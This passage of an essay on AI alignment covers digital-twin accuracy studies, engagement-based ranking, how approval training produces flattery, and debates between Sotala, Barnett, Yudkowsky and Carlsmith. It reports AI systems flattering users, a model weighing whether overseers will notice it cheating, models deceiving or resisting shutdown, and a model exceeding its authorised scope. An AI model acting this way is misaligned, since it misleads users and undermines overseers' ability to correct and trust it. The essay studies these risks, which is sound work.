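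In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI twins of more than 1,000 Americans from transcripts of two-hour interviews. They tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes. The twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Versions given only demographic information reached about 71%. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported a similar figure, 87%, for twins of over 2,000 people who had each answered more than 500 questions.

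Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since no program can be expected to match an answer the person herself would change, but it makes the scores look higher. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the twins in *Twin-2K-500* had an accuracy of about 72% before this division. It adds that Park's data are not public, so others can't check how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

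Peng and colleagues ran a harder test. They invited the people from *Twin-2K-500* back for 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing news articles to applying for jobs, and 1,784 took part. The researchers compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes and measured accuracy by how far apart the two answers were on the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, their answers are one step apart out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.83.

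| What the answers were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model plus 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model plus answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive given that random answers score 0.63. Using the 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over using facts such as age, income and political party, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers did raise the correlation, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who also answer higher than other twins, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

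Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose nearly everyone gives holidays a 6 and tax returns a 2. A twin that always gave the average answer would correlate strongly with almost anyone's answers, even though it contained no information about that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which tested six newer models on data from 2,058 people, therefore measures both kinds of correlation.

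Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error one would expect from asking only eight or ten people. That may be accurate enough for deciding which version of a questionnaire to try first, but not for estimating how many citizens support a new tax.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in models' answers to personality questionnaires. Models often had a low average error because they gave answers typical of the whole population, and most people are fairly typical on most traits. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. Newer models may do better, but a low average error wouldn't show that, because a model can achieve one without learning anything about the person.

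One distortion that Peng and colleagues describe is that twins are too rational. A twin of the woman with the grocery app might therefore choose fruit at eleven at night. This may not be what she would want on reflection, because the restraint may come from the language model. If it does, her neighbour's twin will choose fruit too, even if her neighbour has thought it over and wants cake.

### From clicks and ratings to wants

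Companies have far more data on what people click than on what they would endorse. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how much the two differ on Twitter. For about 800 users, they collected the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected and the most recent posts from the accounts each user followed, and asked the users about both sets.

The audited algorithm selected more political posts that expressed anger and hostility towards the other side. Users said that these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Some users may also have said what they thought a reasonable person ought to say. The audit therefore gives a reason to distrust engagement as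 a measure of what people want, but it doesn't show that stated preferences are a safe replacement.

Ratings of chatbots are closer to a considered judgement than clicks are, but a single score still hides disagreement. In the answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of people asked for. People disagreed about whether a chatbot should behave like a human, and about guardrails, the restrictions on what it will say.

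Suppose 55% of raters prefer a warm, chatty reply and 45% prefer a plain one. A reward model trained on all their ratings gives the chatty reply a slightly higher score, and a chatbot that maximises the score gives everybody the chatty reply. If users share the raters' preferences, 45% of them get the style they like less, although the chatbot could have asked which they preferred.

The survey answers record what people want in little depth. They averaged about 40 words, and people typically spent 13 minutes on the survey's roughly 20 questions. Two people who sorted the answers into values agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that chatbots' continuing false claims show that current training fails to identify what people want. This doesn't follow, because a company may know that its users want accuracy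 and be unable to provide it.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Truthfulness was the most common request in the survey, but training on people's ratings can make a chatbot less truthful. Suppose many users show a chatbot weak business plans, and it can either praise each plan or point out the flaw. Raters are mostly honest, but they like praise and sometimes miss the flaw, so they might pick the praise 60% of the time.

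1. The reward model learns from these picks. By the comparison rule, a 60% preference gives praise a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, while the usual penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour holds them back. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either reply, the best balance between score and penalty is

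odds of praise = e^(0.41/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the chatbot praises the plan 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a nearly constant habit. Nobody asked for flattery, and the chatbot doesn't need any desire to please.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

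Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The user trial could not have been a good safeguard, because it measured approval, and training had just made the model better at winning approval.

Other models flatter people too. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward replies that make users less willing to repair their conflicts.

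A model may flatter a user by praising their plan even when it can recognise a flaw in it. One can often check by presenting the same plan as the work of a stranger, or of a rival whom the user hopes to outdo. If the model then finds the flaw, it could have told the user about it when first asked.

### What the early warnings claimed

Before modern chatbots, critics of AI safety research argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) discusses a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala accepted Richard Loosemore's objection that a machine so bad at interpreting people would have failed much easier tests, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one.

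He then distinguished two claims that he thought safety researchers had confused. The indifference thesis is that an AI system can harm people without being hostile, because it doesn't care about something they care about. People destroy anthills this way when they build houses. The difficulty thesis is that it is very hard to make an AI system care about human values in the right way, even for designers who take strong precautions.

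Sotala once defended the strong form of the difficulty thesis, arguing that human values are complex and fragile. By 2015 he defended only a weaker version, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He changed his mind because learning programs seemed to pick up a great deal about the world as a side effect of simple language tasks. If machines could learn complicated concepts automatically, complexity alone was a weaker reason for pessimism.

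His remaining worry was that an AI system might behave well in tests and later extend what it had learned in a way people would reject. He described someone with strong psychopathic traits who was charming and successful despite having believed for years that crying was a social strategy. This person's behaviour would have passed most tests, although the understanding behind it was wrong.

### Barnett and Yudkowsky on understanding and caring

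In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened part of the earlier case for pessimism. He focused on what pessimists had called the value identification problem, the problem of finding a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do. GPT-4 seemed to provide a rough version of this function that anyone could use. If asked whether throwing someone's mother out of a burning building counts as a rescue, it would give a sensible answer. Barnett didn't claim that pessimists had expected machines to lack any understanding of human values.

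Yudkowsky replied that a very intelligent machine would easily predict people's judgements, but that getting it to care about them would be hard. He later added this distinction to his essay on wishes. The complexity of human wishes makes it harder to get the machine to care about them. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if one could build the machine but did little to show that one could.

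Sotala's essay gives each side some support. As Yudkowsky says, its difficulty thesis was about getting AI to care about what people want. But the reason Sotala gave was that values are hard to specify formally without losing something, and Barnett thought language models had made this easier. It is therefore unfair to say the pessimists predicted that machines couldn't understand people, though success in understanding is still relevant to their argument.

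Readers of the exchange disagreed about how much a usable function is worth. A short piece of code could use it by having an AI system ask GPT-4 what is good. A sceptic answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI system safe. Others replied that the comparison is unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to everything the system was processing.

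One objection is that a better understanding of the world makes bad goals easier to specify as well as good ones. Suppose a crude system needs 1,000 bits to describe the goal "do what people value" and 990 to describe "do what gets high ratings", while a system with a better understanding needs only 30 and 20. If training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves the chance that the system learns a goal, then the second goal is about 1,000 times as likely as the first in both systems, and the better understanding has made no difference. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the tendency of AI systems to flatter users shows that the second goal is a serious possibility.

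It is also hard to show that a language model only predicts people's values and has none of its own. One of Barnett's defenders asked what evidence would distinguish a model that wants to complete a task from one that only predicts text in which the task gets completed. Companies first train these models to predict text, but that doesn't settle what later training has produced inside them. The practical question is whether a system that can say what people want also does it when that differs from what its training rewarded.

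### When the word "values" stops referring to one thing

Suppose designers manage to give an AI system the goal of promoting whatever a person values. Early on, the system might have a simple model of the woman with the grocery app, in which one component represents her values and includes an entry about eating less sugar. The designers tie the system's goal to that component, and the system behaves well.

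The system then learns much more psychology, and its new model of her includes a craving at night, a resolution at breakfast, what she believes her values are, and what she will probably believe in ten years. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain has a single scale of value, which suggests that the system might never find one component to replace the old one. Its goal is still to serve "her values", but nothing in its model clearly matches that phrase any longer.

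Something similar happened with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Jewellers could keep calling both jade because little depended on it, but for an AI system, a lot could depend on the choice. If it attached its goal to the craving, it would send more cake. If it attached its goal to her predicted future beliefs, it might try to change those beliefs. It would make this choice after its designers had tested it, perhaps without any sign that its behaviour was about to change.

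One proposed remedy is to use people's own preferences about how others should model them. The woman in the thought experiment might object to being treated as a collection of urges, and a system that detected this could return to its simpler model of her. But it would have to use the more detailed model to interpret the objection itself, and returning to the simpler one would mean discarding information that might help her. So far the worry rests on a thought experiment, but it shows why a correct goal at the start might not be enough.

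### Whether systems misunderstand their limits or disregard them

People usually want an AI system to stay within what they have authorised, and this is much easier to state than a theory of their values. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

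OpenAI's finding that the model was unreliable doesn't show whether it misunderstood what people wanted or disregarded it. Suppose a shopping assistant with a limit of £60 spends £64. It may have treated the limit as excluding the delivery charge, or it may have represented the limit correctly but given more weight to completing the order.

To help determine whether a violation came from misunderstanding, one could describe the same action to the model in a separate conversation and ask whether it was authorised. If the answer was no, the model probably had not misunderstood. If restating the limit more precisely stopped the violations, misunderstanding would be the better explanation.

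Some older evidence points more towards models disregarding what people want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses transcripts, published by OpenAI and the research group Apollo, in which a model considers whether to cheat on a task. In one, the model reasons about possible watchers who "cannot see internal reasoning" but could still analyse what it does. The model seems to have some idea that people would object, since it considers whether they will notice.

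The transcript is inconclusive because much of it is garbled, with phrases such as "they parted illusions" recurring without any clear meaning, and because it may not accurately describe what produced the model's behaviour. Carlsmith finds it creepy but thinks it is open to interpretation. He adds that when current models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly seem to pursue recognisable ends, such as finishing the task or being helpful. He hasn't yet seen a worrying case in which a model broke the rules in pursuit of a strange long-term goal.

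If that is right, AI systems usually fail in the same way as a person who is rewarded for results and learns to treat rules as obstacles, even if she could recite them. This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it, but not his more specific fear that machines will have goals of their own that leave no room for people.

### Whether safe behaviour needs human-like motives

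Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happened to work well in training. They expect a superintelligent system to then take over and create a world that satisfies those drives and is worthless to people. Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks only for himself, thinks it plausible that the drives will be strange but doesn't think disaster follows from that.

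Much of his case depends on distinguishing two aims. The first is to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which people would trust to reshape the future without ever correcting the AI. Its values would have to be almost exactly right, because extreme optimisation can turn a small omission from them into an enormous loss. The second is to build an AI system that follows instructions safely. Such a system needs a strong aversion to certain actions, such as deceiving people or resisting correction, but it doesn't need to want the same future as people do.

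On this view, a machine doesn't need the sympathy or pride that Byrnes hopes to reproduce in it. A grocery assistant could have no feeling for the woman's health or pleasure and still refuse to exceed her budget or secretly change her order. It could also refuse to help her do something terrible, as a conscientious objector would, without trying to stop anyone from switching it off.

In a December 2025 talk on the same subject, Carlsmith compared AI systems to programs that classify images. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a program classifies it as a school bus, although no person would be fooled. The program therefore classifies images in a strange way, but it may still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, an AI system with strange motives will behave oddly in some situations. To conclude that this will lead to disaster, one must also show that the system will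 encounter those situations and that its odd behaviour in them will be catastrophic.

Carlsmith also accuses some pessimists of counting the evidence selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many took this as a sign that alignment is hard. By the same reasoning, they should count the much better behaviour of most chatbots since then as evidence against that view. This is fair, as long as the good behaviour comes from situations where misbehaving would have given the chatbot some advantage. A polite answer to a question about recipes is little evidence of what a system would do if breaking a rule were the easiest way to finish its task.

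The acceptable error rate for an AI system depends on how many chances it has to do harm. A system that rejects a forbidden action 9,999 times out of 10,000 will still take that action about 100 times in a million opportunities. For a grocery assistant, this means some refunds. For a system that could copy itself out of its developer's control, even one failure might be unacceptable. A capable system with a goal may also search for harmful actions that its rules fail to forbid, whereas an image classifier doesn't search for photographs that fool it.

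Carlsmith acknowledges this last problem. A system that wants some long-term result may find a way to get it that its aversions don't quite rule out, and strange motives make it harder for people to foresee what that way will be. He also doubts that Russell's remedy, making the machine uncertain about people's preferences, will keep it deferential for long. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives could work, but he still considers it extremely dangerous.

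His proposal reduces the problem of what "values" refers to, because whether the woman authorised an order is mostly a matter of record, however much psychology the system learns. But it makes the report about GPT-6.1 Astra more worrying. If safety depends on AI systems doing only what people have authorised, rather than on sharing their values, then a model that doesn't reliably stay within its scope fails at the easier of the two tasks.
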